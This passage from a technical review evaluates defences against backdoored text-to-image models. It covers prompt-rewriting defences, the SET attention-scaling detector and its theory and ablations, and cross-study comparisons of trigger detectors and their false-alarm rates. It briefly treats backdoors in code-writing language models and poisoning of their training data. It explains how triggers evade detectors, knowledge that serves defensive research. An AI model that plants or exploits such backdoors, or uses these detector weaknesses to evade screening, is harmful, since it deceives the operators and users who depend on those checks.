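The rewriting defences published in 2026 seem to be mostly for language models. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) tests attacks on models that write code for chip design. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded about 89% of the time. Paraphrasing the request lowered this to 24% on one of two benchmarks. Some attacks survived because GPT-5, which did the paraphrasing, kept the trigger words, and the outcome then depended on how the code model responded to similar wording.

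The study's own method extracts only the functional requirements from a request. This can remove a trigger such as the word "security" if the circuit works the same without it. A program can't separate an image prompt's requirements from its description in this way, because the details described, such as the old man, the pigeons and the park, are the requirements.

*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) rewrites language models' training data instead of users' requests. This could help developers keep a backdoor from forming, but someone who downloads a finished image model can't use this method.

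For image models, the closest new work is the NDDL detector, which finds the trigger in a flagged prompt by replacing each word with words of little meaning. Li and colleagues select the substitutes by trying them on clean prompts and keeping those that barely change the suspicion score. An operator could go further and generate the picture from the prompt with only the trigger words replaced. The user would lose nothing if the trigger were "mignneko", but if it were a situation, replacing it would again remove part of the request.

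### Automatic prompt expansion

Some image generators already use a language model to expand short prompts, aiming for better pictures. This resembles PEPPER, except that the expanded prompt is usually meant to stay close to the user's meaning. The expansion should therefore remove some string triggers as a side effect, but nobody seems to have published measurements of this.

The closest measurement of prompt rewriting tested openly harmful requests rather than backdoor triggers. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) had GPT-5.4 rewrite these requests using an instruction adapted from the prompt-enhancement template of FLUX-2-dev, a current image model. The share of unsafe prompts fell from 100% to 42.7% on average across five test sets. Rewriting was much less effective when the harmful content was text meant to appear in the picture.

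These figures don't carry over to backdoors. A language model can recognise a request for gore and tone it down, but a prompt about an old man feeding pigeons contains nothing to tone down. The instruction also required the model to preserve the visual content, which is sensible for a service that wants satisfied users but would preserve a meaning trigger too.

An operator relying on prompt expansion would also need to check that it rewrites the whole prompt. If it copies the user's text and adds a few sentences about lighting, every string trigger remains. The operator can measure this without a backdoored model by putting known trigger strings into ordinary prompts and counting how many remain unchanged after expansion.

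### Damage that remains without the trigger

Even a rewrite that removes every trigger leaves the model unchanged. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, found that a backdoor in the text encoder can distort clean prompts whose meaning is close to the target. One model had a backdoor meant to turn pictures black and white when the prompt contained a trigger. Given the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger, the model produced a colour picture.

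Chen and Zhu measured the distortion by comparing each prompt's vector in the backdoored encoder with its vector in a clean one:

$$\text{SDS}(x)=1-\cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\,f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

The score is 0 if the backdoor hasn't changed the vector's direction. For the black-and-white backdoor, prompts related to the target had an average score 9.4 times that of similar prompts with neutral words such as "photo". The ratio was 3.2 for a backdoor that blurs pictures and 1.5 for one whose target is a dog. Ordinary quality tests can miss this because few of their prompts mention the target.

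Chen and Zhu describe PEPPER and T2IShield as focused on the trigger, and point out that such defences leave this damage largely unexamined. A rewritten prompt still passes through the same encoder. With early versions of Stable Diffusion, a simpler remedy is for the deployer to replace the text encoder with a clean copy of CLIP's, which removes both a backdoor in the encoder and the distortion without changing the user's prompt.

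## Detecting triggers by rescaling the model's attention

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li et al., April 2026) presents a detector called SET. Unlike defences that rewrite the prompt, SET gives the model the user's exact prompt but disturbs its attention layers for a few denoising steps, then measures how much the cross-attention output changes. Li and colleagues adapted the idea from detectors for image classifiers, one of which amplifies the classifier's parameters and checks whether its confidence stays the same.

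### What the scaling factor does

SET multiplies the cross-attention scores by a factor λ before the softmax turns them into weights:

$$R^{\lambda}=\text{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

S is the table of scores, V contains the tokens' values, and $R^{\lambda}$ is the layer's output. A factor of 1 changes nothing. A factor below 1 shrinks the gaps between the scores, which makes the weights more equal, while a factor above 1 widens the gaps, so the token with the highest score gets almost all the weight.

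Suppose there are only two tokens, a stronger one with a value of 1 and a weaker one with a value of 0, so the output equals the stronger token's weight. The stronger token scores 1 point higher than the weaker one in a clean prompt and 4 points higher in a triggered prompt, where it is the trigger. The shift in the table is the squared difference between the output and its usual level.

| Factor λ | Output, clean | Shift, clean | Output, triggered | Shift, triggered |
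|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.033 | 0.69 | 0.085 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.025 | 0.77 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.072 | 1.000 | 0.0003 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.072 | 1.000 | 0.0003 |

The triggered prompt shifts more with the small factors, because the trigger has more weight to lose, and hardly shifts with the large ones, because the trigger already had 98% of the weight.

Real triggers don't necessarily follow this pattern. Li and colleagues plotted the shifts for four backdoors and found a gap between triggered and clean prompts in each, but the direction of the gap depended on the backdoor. A rule that flags only large shifts would miss some triggers, so SET learns which shifts clean prompts produce and flags any prompt whose shifts look different.

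### From shifts to a decision

SET first runs the model normally for five denoising steps and records the output of the cross-attention layers that have a 16 by 16 grid in the UNet's down and up blocks. The down blocks shrink the image grid and the up blocks enlarge it again. SET then repeats the five steps with cross-attention scaled by each of the factors 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20, and computes the mean squared difference from the normal output. During these repeats it also scales self-attention, through which image positions exchange information, so that the disturbance spreads further, but it measures only the cross-attention output. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has five such layers, so each prompt yields 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 numbers, one for each combination of factor, step and layer.

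The operator runs 1,000 clean prompts through the suspect model to learn what is normal. SET standardises each of the 125 numbers by subtracting its clean average and dividing by its standard deviation. A small network, the encoder $g_\theta$, then compresses each prompt's numbers into a short vector. SET averages the vectors of the clean prompts, drops the few that lie furthest from that average, and averages the rest to get a fixed centre c.

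Training fits a sphere around that centre. The method comes from anomaly detection, where a program learns from normal cases alone. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, trained a network specifically for this purpose, whereas earlier methods had adapted networks trained for other tasks. SET minimises

$$R^2+\frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\;\lVert g_\theta(\tilde f(x_i))-c\rVert^2-R^2\right)$$

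Here R is the radius of the sphere (not the earlier layer output), N is the number of clean prompts, and $\tilde f(x_i)$ is the standardised list of shifts for prompt $x_i$. The first term favours a small sphere. The second penalises only clean prompts outside the sphere, and the penalty grows the farther out they are.

The constant ν sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose N is 1,000 and ν is 0.05, so νN is 50. If 80 prompts lie outside the sphere, raising R² by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the first term but removes 80 × 0.01 / 50 = 0.016 from the second, so the sphere grows. If 20 lie outside, the second term falls by only 0.004, so the sphere shrinks. It stops changing when about 50 prompts, or 5%, lie outside. The survey *One-Class Classification* (2021) describes ν as an upper limit on the share of outliers. Li and colleagues don't report their value of ν, so an operator can't tell what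 false-alarm rate to expect.

An encoder that sends every prompt to the centre achieves the best possible score on this objective, because both terms become zero, but it detects nothing. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) warns that this type of training is not fully robust against such a collapse. SET's results show that it avoided a complete collapse, but Li and colleagues don't describe a specific safeguard.

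For a new prompt, SET computes the vector in the same way and flags the prompt if the vector lies outside the sphere. The radius is sometimes poorly chosen. On a structure trigger, SET had an AUROC of 92.9% but an accuracy of 64.9%. With equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, that accuracy means the detection rate was about 30 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. The rates could have been 35% and 5%, for example, or 95% and 65%. *RankShift* (2026), a study of anomalies in computer logs, reports a similar gap. In one test, the AUROC was 98.3%, but a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms caught only 21% of the anomalies.

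### What the theorem proves

Li and colleagues support SET with a theorem about one layer at one denoising step. Let $\bar D_c(\lambda)$ be the average shift for a group of prompts c, either the clean or the triggered ones. Then

$$\bar D_c(\lambda)=\Gamma_c(\lambda-1)^2+o\big((\lambda-1)^2\big)$$

The last term is a remainder that becomes negligible next to (λ − 1)² as λ approaches 1. The coefficient $\Gamma_c$ measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in λ. If the two groups have different coefficients, their average shifts differ for every λ ≠ 1 that is close enough to 1.

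The proof is short in outline. Near λ = 1, the output changes by about (λ − 1) times its rate of change, G. Squaring this and averaging over the prompts gives the formula. For two tokens with weights $p_1$ and $p_2$, scores a and b, and values $v_1$ and $v_2$, the rate is

$$G=p_1p_2(a-b)(v_1-v_2)$$

In the example, G is 0.73 × 0.27 × 1 × 1 ≈ 0.197 for the clean prompt and 0.98 × 0.018 × 4 × 1 ≈ 0.071 for the triggered one. The coefficients are the squares of these values, about 0.039 and 0.005.

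The mathematics is sound, but it explains little about backdoors, because the theorem assumes that the coefficients differ, and a defender needs to know whether they do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't derive this difference. The proof also doesn't depend on a trigger, so it would apply equally well to prompts about cats and prompts about dogs. In the paper's test of the trigger "beautiful cat", the clean prompts were random captions and the triggered ones were all about cats, so SET may partly have detected the subject rather than the trigger.

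A difference in averages also doesn't guarantee that a detector can classify single prompts. If clean shifts average 10.0 and triggered ones 10.1, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, the AUROC is about 51%.

SET's factors are also far from 1, and Li and colleagues accept that the formula may not be accurate at such distances. At λ = 0.2, the formula predicts a shift of 0.003 for the triggered prompt in the example and 0.025 for the clean one. The true shifts are 0.085 and 0.033, so it wrongly predicts a larger shift for the clean prompt. At λ = 20, it predicts a shift of 14 for the clean prompt, although an output between 0 and 1 can't shift by more than 1. The formula also treats the scores in each layer as fixed, whereas SET scales many layers at once, and scaling one layer changes the scores in later ones.

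### How much the settings matter

The evidence for SET is therefore experimental. Li and colleagues tested it on five backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured an average AUROC of 95.1%. They then changed one setting at a time.

| Change from the default | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 84.8% |
| All layers | 64.7% | 63.3% |
| Up blocks only | 56.0% | 59.4% |
| Down blocks only | 57.9% | 68.8% |
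| No scaling of self-attention | 33.8% | 51.8% |
| Only factors below 1 | 34.3% | 59.5% |
| Only factors above 1 | 77.6% | 75.3% |
| Scaling after the softmax | 45.7% | 53.3% |
| 600 clean prompts | 37.8% | 54.9% |
| 800 clean prompts | 61.8% | 63.7% |
| 1,200 clean prompts | 44.5% | 62.1% |
| 1,500 clean prompts | 70.1% | 74.7% |

Some of these drops make sense. Scaling after the softmax only multiplies a layer's output by λ, so varying λ adds no information about how the softmax divides attention among the tokens. Using only factors above 1, or only factors below 1, discards half of the comparison.

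Scaling cross-attention alone gave an AUROC well below chance, meaning that triggered prompts usually lay closer to the centre than clean ones did. This result is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the theorem covers only cross-attention. Li and colleagues suggest that scaling self-attention reveals more of the difference because it affects how the disturbance spreads through the image.

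The number of clean prompts is the most worrying setting. Adding 200 prompts to the default 1,000 cut the AUROC by half, and adding another 300 raised it to 70.1%. Li and colleagues explain that extra prompts can make the clean region too large and varied. But the AUROC depends only on how prompts rank by distance from the centre, so a larger radius can't lower it directly. Their explanation also doesn't account for the recovery at 1,500. Chance differences between training runs could produce this pattern, and the paper gives only one AUROC per setting, with no spread over repeated runs.

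Detection also depends on the choice of denoising steps. The AUROC was 95.1% for the first five steps, compared with 14.3%, 42.0%, 68.3% and 30.8% for settings labelled 1, 3, 7 and 9. Li and colleagues consider the earliest features unstable and the later ones less informative.

The default seems to have been the best of the tested settings on the same five backdoors, which would make its score optimistic. A deployer facing an unknown backdoor has no triggered prompts to repeat this tuning with. NaviT2I depends much less on such choices. When Zhai and colleagues restricted it to particular blocks or types of layer, its average AUROC over three backdoors stayed between 88.0% and 94.0%, compared with 94.1% with all layers.

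### When users' prompts differ from the clean examples

A detector that learns only from clean prompts suits a deployer who can collect ordinary prompts but doesn't know the trigger. The deployer doesn't have to guess whether the trigger is a letter, a phrase or a situation, or what the backdoor adds to the picture. Detection only requires that the trigger change the model's response to scaling in a way that clean prompts don't.

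NDDL, the September 2026 detector from Li and colleagues, uses the same principle. It trains a network on clean prompts to predict how the model's internal state changes from one denoising step to the next, and flags prompts with large prediction errors. Its theory is more useful for single prompts. If the error for normal changes never exceeds η, any trigger that makes the change in one step differ from normal by more than 2η produces a larger error than a clean prompt can. But this helps only if η stays small for clean prompts unlike those in training.

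SET has the same difficulty, because an unusual prompt isn't necessarily a triggered one. Li and colleagues took their prompts from MS COCO's photo captions. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that these captions are consistently short, while real users' prompts vary more in length. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) also found that users' prompts differ considerably from the captions used to train image models.

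Suppose 5% of plain captions and half of keyword-string prompts fall outside the sphere. If a quarter of the clean prompts on a service are keyword strings and the rest are plain captions, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 16%.

Nobody seems to have measured this for SET, but anomaly detectors in other fields have the problem. According to *When Normality Shifts* (2026), a study of tabular data, existing methods generally assume that normal data stay the same between training and use. In product inspection, *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) tested detectors that compare photographs with normal examples. Two simple changes in how the photographs were taken lowered the detectors' AUROC by between 9.7 and 34.1 points. A new threshold can correct detectors whose scores mainly moved up or down, but not those that became worse at telling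 normal products from defective ones.

An operator could train SET on prompts from the service itself. *Renormaly* (2026), another study of product inspection, recovered most of the lost accuracy by adding a few normal images from the new setting. A similar gain is less certain for SET, because its performance varies erratically with the number of training prompts. A log of real prompts may also contain the trigger. A few triggered prompts among 1,000 should do little harm, since SET drops outliers when it computes the centre and allows some prompts to fall outside the sphere. But if the trigger is a common situation, SET could learn to treat it as normal.

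### Informed attackers and running cost

Li and colleagues' introduction mentions good results in "adaptive settings", which normally means tests against an attacker who knows the defence, but the paper includes no such experiment. Zhai and colleagues did test NaviT2I against backdoors trained to disturb the network less. Either the backdoor stopped working reliably, or NaviT2I still detected it with an AUROC of at least 93.6%. Without a comparable test, SET's scores apply only to attackers who aren't trying to evade it.

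The paper also gives no running time, but its procedure is enough to estimate one. SET does one normal run and five scaled ones, each with five denoising steps, for a total of 30. On the graphics card that Zhai and colleagues used, 50 steps took about 7.4 seconds, so SET would need about 4.5 seconds per prompt, compared with 1.2 for NaviT2I. The model can reuse the five normal steps for the picture, which reduces the added wait for a clean prompt to about 3.7 seconds. At 4.5 seconds each, the 1,000 clean prompts would take about 75 minutes, and the operator would have to run them again for every new model.

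## How the detectors compare on the same attacks

Each detector did well in the paper that introduced it, but the papers used different backdoors, prompts and settings. Li and colleagues, who developed SET, ran it and six other detectors on the same five backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For four of the backdoors, they used 1,000 photo captions from MS-COCO, half of them with the trigger. They don't say how they chose the prompts for the fifth, a structure trigger.

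The table gives AUROC in per cent, with accuracy in brackets. Random guessing would score 50 on both. BadT2I, from Zhai and colleagues' 2023 study, is a family of backdoors that change a patch, an object or the style of the picture.

| Detector | Look-alike letter | Word | BadT2I | "beautiful cat" | Sentence structure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SET | 99.6 (97.9) | 99.6 (96.9) | 99.9 (99.3) | 83.4 (65.1) | 92.9 (64.9) | 95.1 (84.8) |
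| DAA-S | 96.0 (94.3) | 82.0 (85.5) | 97.3 (98.0) | 76.6 (65.0) | 78.3 (48.6) | 86.0 (78.3) |
| NaviT2I | 99.9 (88.2) | 99.5 (93.2) | 99.9 (93.1) | 70.8 (61.2) | 54.9 (52.1) | 85.0 (77.6) |
| DAA-I | 84.0 (87.9) | 74.8 (74.1) | 87.6 (92.1) | 79.1 (73.1) | 72.1 (46.8) | 79.5 (74.8) |
| T2IShield, covariance | 99.9 (98.4) | 96.1 (86.8) | 99.8 (97.0) | 45.0 (49.7) | 5.5 (49.2) | 69.3 (76.2) |
| T2IShield, distance | 99.9 (85.7) | 73.3 (67.6) | 72.3 (64.4) | 36.3 (42.4) | 40.9 (40.1) | 64.5 (60.0) |
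| UFID | 37.4 (50.1) | 99.9 (99.8) | 28.7 (50.1) | 49.0 (51.8) | 13.7 (50.0) | 45.7 (60.4) |

SET has the highest average AUROC, but it doesn't lead on every backdoor. On the first three, NaviT2I's AUROC is within 0.3 points of SET's. About a quarter of SET's lead over NaviT2I comes from "beautiful cat", and the rest comes from the structure trigger. On "beautiful cat", SET may have partly detected the subject of the prompts instead of the trigger. NaviT2I can't benefit from the subject in the same way, because it compares the words of a prompt only with one another.

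### The structure trigger

The covariance detector's AUROC of 5.5%, the lowest in the table, means that it rated the triggered prompt less suspicious than the clean one in 94.5% of pairs. Its score separated the two groups very well, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 94.5%, slightly better than SET's 92.9%. Reversing UFID's score would raise its AUROC from 13.7% to 86.3%.

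An operator can't just reverse the score, because that would turn the covariance detector's 99.9% on look-alike letters into 0.1%, and the operator doesn't know which kind of trigger the model has. Flagging both unusually high and unusually low scores would cover both cases but cause more false alarms. If the operator cuts off 5% of clean prompts at each end, 10% of them are flagged. SET works somewhat like this, since it flags prompts that lie far from the clean ones in any direction. That may be why it correctly ranked prompts with triggers as more suspicious than clean ones.

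It's unclear why the covariance detector got the direction wrong. T2IShield's classifier learns from labelled examples of other backdoors, and a structure trigger might shift the attention maps the opposite way. The choice of prompts could also be the cause, since prompts that all follow one grammatical pattern may differ from random captions in length and wording, which could affect the attention maps even in a clean model. Those differences could also have raised SET's score, because SET flags whatever is unlike its clean examples. Running the same prompts through a clean copy of the model would show how much of the separation comes from the backdoor.

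SET's accuracy of 64.9% is low for such a high AUROC. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same spread, a well-placed threshold would give about 85% accuracy, so SET's threshold was badly placed for this backdoor.

The other columns suggest that SET's errors on the structure trigger were mostly missed attacks, not false alarms. On the first three backdoors, SET's accuracy was at least 96.9%, so it mislabelled at most 31 prompts in 1,000. Even if all 31 were clean, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.2%. If the rate was about the same for the structure trigger, and half of the prompts were triggered, an accuracy of 64.9% means that SET caught between 30% and 36% of the triggered prompts.

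That is still the best result for this trigger. The other six detectors had accuracies between 40.1% and 52.1%, so none was clearly better than guessing at the thresholds used in this test. DAA-S ranked the prompts fairly well, with an AUROC of 78.3%, but its accuracy was 48.6%. UFID's accuracy was 50.0%, which is typical of a detector that gives almost every prompt the same label.

### Why the studies disagree

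Two earlier studies, by Zhai and colleagues (NaviT2I) and Wang and colleagues (Dynamic Attention Analysis), tested some of the same detectors on the same families of backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table compares their AUROCs with those from the SET paper. A dash marks a combination that the study didn't test.

| Detector | Backdoor | Zhai and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
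|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, distance | look-alike letter | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| NaviT2I | look-alike letter | 99.9% | – | 99.9% |
| UFID | word | 95.7% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| UFID | look-alike letter | 72.9% | 98.3% | 37.4% |
| UFID | BadT2I | 47.6% | 70.1% | 28.7% |
| T2IShield, covariance | BadT2I | 62.1% | 50.3% | 99.8% |
| DAA-S | BadT2I | – | 61.3% | 97.3% |
| T2IShield, covariance | sentence structure | – | 81.5% | 5.5% |
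| UFID | sentence structure | – | 65.6% | 13.7% |

The first three rows agree well. In the others, the same detector ranges from nearly perfect to no better than guessing, or worse.

Studies disagree about BadT2I partly because the name covers different backdoors. Zhai and colleagues list a version in their preprint's appendix that changes one patch of the image. Wang and colleagues used versions that swap one object for another, such as a dog for a cat. Li and colleagues don't say which version they used, but they group it with backdoors that work on any caption, so it probably wasn't an object swap.

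T2IShield is designed for triggers that take over the whole picture, so its scores of 62.1% for a patch and 50.3% for an object are unsurprising. The 99.8% in the test by Li and colleagues is much harder to explain. They may have trained the covariance classifier on examples closer to the test, making detection easier. But DAA-S doesn't use that classifier, and it also scored far higher in their test than in the one by Wang and colleagues. Li and colleagues' backdoored model may therefore have left stronger traces in the attention maps.

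UFID's results depend on how many pictures it compares. Zhai and colleagues generated four per prompt, while Wang and colleagues used 15 variations, which should give a steadier estimate of how alike the pictures are. The choice of trigger letter may also matter. Zhai and colleagues used one from the Oriya script, while Wang and colleagues trained models on six letters and tested two. Changing the prompts and model version made less difference. UFID's AUROC fell from 72.9% to 66.8% when Zhai and colleagues repeated their test with Flickr captions and Stable Diffusion 1.5.

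The studies also treat failed attacks differently. Wang and colleagues removed every triggered prompt that didn't produce the target, as judged by two image-and-text models. Zhai and colleagues did this only for the two backdoors that change an object. Li and colleagues mention no such filter. If a trigger has no effect on a prompt, a detector has little to find, so the prompt should score like a clean one.

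Trigger failures could explain why NaviT2I's score on "beautiful cat" drops from 85.5% in its own paper to 70.8% in the SET paper. If NaviT2I still scores 85.5% on prompts where the trigger works and 50% where it fails, a 41% failure rate would account for the whole drop, since 0.59 × 85.5 + 0.41 × 50 ≈ 71. A failure rate that high is plausible, because this backdoor hardly worked on long prompts in the PEPPER tests.

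Neither failed attacks nor anything in the published settings explains UFID's AUROC of 37.4% on look-alike letters, though. Failed attacks pull an AUROC towards 50%, not below it.

For the structure trigger, Wang and colleagues matched their prompts more carefully. In their example, the triggered prompt puts the child at the table before the drawing, and the clean prompt has the same words in a more usual order, so the two have the same subject and length. On prompts like these, all five detectors had AUROCs above 65%, so none had reversed scores. This supports the suspicion that the choice of prompts contributed to the reversed scores in the SET paper. However, the covariance detector and UFID had F1 scores of 0.0% on this trigger, meaning they caught no triggered prompts at their chosen thresholds.

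Wang and colleagues also created T2IShield and the structure trigger, so they should know how to run both properly. But they aren't neutral, because the comparison includes their newer method.

Each team tested its own detector against rivals, so none is neutral, and each found its own to be the best on average. In their respective papers, NaviT2I led by 18 points of AUROC, SET by 9 and DAA-S by 8. This can happen without bad faith, because researchers know their own method well and tune it for the test, but often run the others with default settings.

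The effect is clear in the study by Wang and colleagues, who tuned the thresholds for Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA) to the kinds of backdoor in the test but kept the old threshold for T2IShield's distance detector. DAA-S beat that detector by 38 points in F1 score, which depends on the threshold, but by only 8 points in AUROC, which doesn't.

The most reliable figures are therefore those that a rival team has reproduced, and NaviT2I has the best record of this. In the SET paper's tests, NaviT2I did about as well on look-alike letters and words as it did in its own paper, and slightly better on BadT2I.

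### A harder test on LoRAs

NaviT2I did less well when Liu and Zhang compared it and GrainPS with TokenScanner on LoRAs. They gave both detectors a prompt containing the real trigger for each backdoored LoRA and a clean prompt for each popular public one. The table shows the results for some of the seven kinds of backdoor.

| | GrainPS | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, adjective that changes the style | 85.8% | 100.0% |
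| Detection rate, look-alike letters (two kinds of backdoor) | 63.3% and 84.2% | 91.7% and 90.0% |
| Detection rate, secret keyword | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| Detection rate, common keyword | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Detection rate, all seven kinds | 59.9% | 73.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 18.5% | 26.1% |

Neither detector worked when the trigger was a common keyword. Both flagged a smaller share of those triggered prompts than of clean prompts on ordinary LoRAs. All these triggers are strings, so a detector can fail badly even on triggers that a list could include.

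Liu and Zhang also compared their own method against rival detectors. They had to adapt detectors designed to screen many prompts for one model, and they judged each LoRA by a single prompt.

### False alarms at realistic rates

In most of these tests, half of the prompts contain a trigger, but on a real service almost none would. NaviT2I's usual threshold, 1.2 standard deviations above the clean mean, would be a problem there because it flags about 11.5% of clean prompts if their scores are normally distributed.

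Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 100 of them triggered, and the detector catches 90% of those. It correctly flags 90 prompts and wrongly flags about 115,000, so only about one flagged prompt in 1,280 contains a trigger. An operator who refuses every flagged prompt would refuse about one clean prompt in nine.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more triggers. The next table assumes that the triggered scores are also normally distributed, with the same spread as the clean ones. The AUROC is then 96%, close to NaviT2I's average in its own main test.

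| Threshold, in standard deviations above the clean mean | Triggered prompts caught, out of 100 | False alarms per million prompts | Flags for each correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 90 | 115,000 | 1,280 |
| 2 | 68 | 22,700 | 333 |
| 3 | 30 | 1,350 | 46 |
| 4 | 6 | 32 | 6 |

No row in the table would satisfy an operator. Even at four standard deviations, most flags are wrong, and the detector misses 94 of the 100 triggered prompts. An AUROC of 96% is far too low when triggers are this rare.

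The true number of false alarms may be higher than the normal distribution predicts. Liu and Zhang's measured rate of 26.1% for NaviT2I would mean about 261,000 false alarms per million prompts. GrainPS, at 18.5%, would raise about 184,000. The public LoRAs may have changed the scores of clean prompts, or those scores may not follow a normal distribution.

NaviT2I's results support the same conclusion. In the second test by Zhai and colleagues, on Flickr captions, it had an AUROC of 99.9% when the trigger was a look-alike letter, but an accuracy of only 87.1%. Its scores therefore separated clean and triggered prompts almost perfectly, so nearly all the errors must come from a misplaced threshold. If they were all false alarms, it flagged about 26% of clean prompts. False alarms would make sense because the threshold came from the test on shorter captions, and a longer prompt has more words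 that might stand out by chance.

An operator can send flagged prompts to a slower check instead of refusing them. T2IShield's halving search takes 39 seconds per prompt, so 115,000 false alarms would take about 52 days on one graphics card. Generating the million pictures on the same card would take about 162 days, so the extra time is large but not prohibitive. However, the halving search works only if the trigger determines the whole picture.

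Detectors that learn only from clean prompts have the same problem. NDDL also sets its threshold a chosen number of standard deviations above the clean mean, and some clean prompts fall outside SET's boundary. For a fair comparison, researchers could fix the false-alarm rate at, say, one in 1,000 and report how many triggered prompts each detector catches. Measuring a rate that low takes many more clean prompts than the 500 or 1,000 in these tests, because researchers would expect only one false alarm in 1,000 clean prompts.

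### Tests on meaning triggers and newer models

None of the comparisons above includes a meaning trigger, and neither do the tests in the papers that introduced SET, GrainPS, Dynamic Attention Analysis and PEPPER. The study that introduced the meaning trigger tested it against T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I. According to its ablation, the attention detectors failed largely because of something other than the trigger, so their failure is weak evidence that attention maps can't reveal a meaning trigger.

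SET's result on the structure trigger doesn't show whether it can detect a trigger in ordinary wording. A prompt in a fixed grammatical pattern may look odd beside ordinary captions, and SET is built to detect such differences. But a prompt about an old man feeding pigeons could be an ordinary caption, so SET could flag it only by detecting the backdoor's effect on the model.

A test on meaning triggers would need clean prompts that nearly match the trigger, such as an old man photographing pigeons. Otherwise a detector could score well just by recognising pigeons, much as SET may have recognised cats. The triggered prompts would need to vary in wording and length, and the researchers should also run both sets through a clean model.

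Most of the evidence also comes from old image models. Li and colleagues ran their main comparison of SET with the other detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. Wang and colleagues also tried Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Realistic Vision, but only with look-alike letters. In a small test on Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 2024, NaviT2I's accuracy was 88.7% for the look-alike letter that replaces the whole picture and 74.3% for the one that changes the style. T2IShield needs the attention maps of a UNet, so Zhai and colleagues couldn't run it on this model.

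The broadest test on newer models evaluates NDDL, by Li and colleagues, a different team from the one behind SET. It covers SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α as well as Stable Diffusion 1.5, and its prompts come from real users, via DiffusionDB, rather than from photo captions. But it uses only string triggers, and it compares NDDL with detectors including UFID, T2IShield and NaviT2I, but not with SET, GrainPS, Dynamic Attention Analysis or PEPPER. The evidence for SET's advantage on the structure trigger therefore comes from a single paper and a model from 2022.
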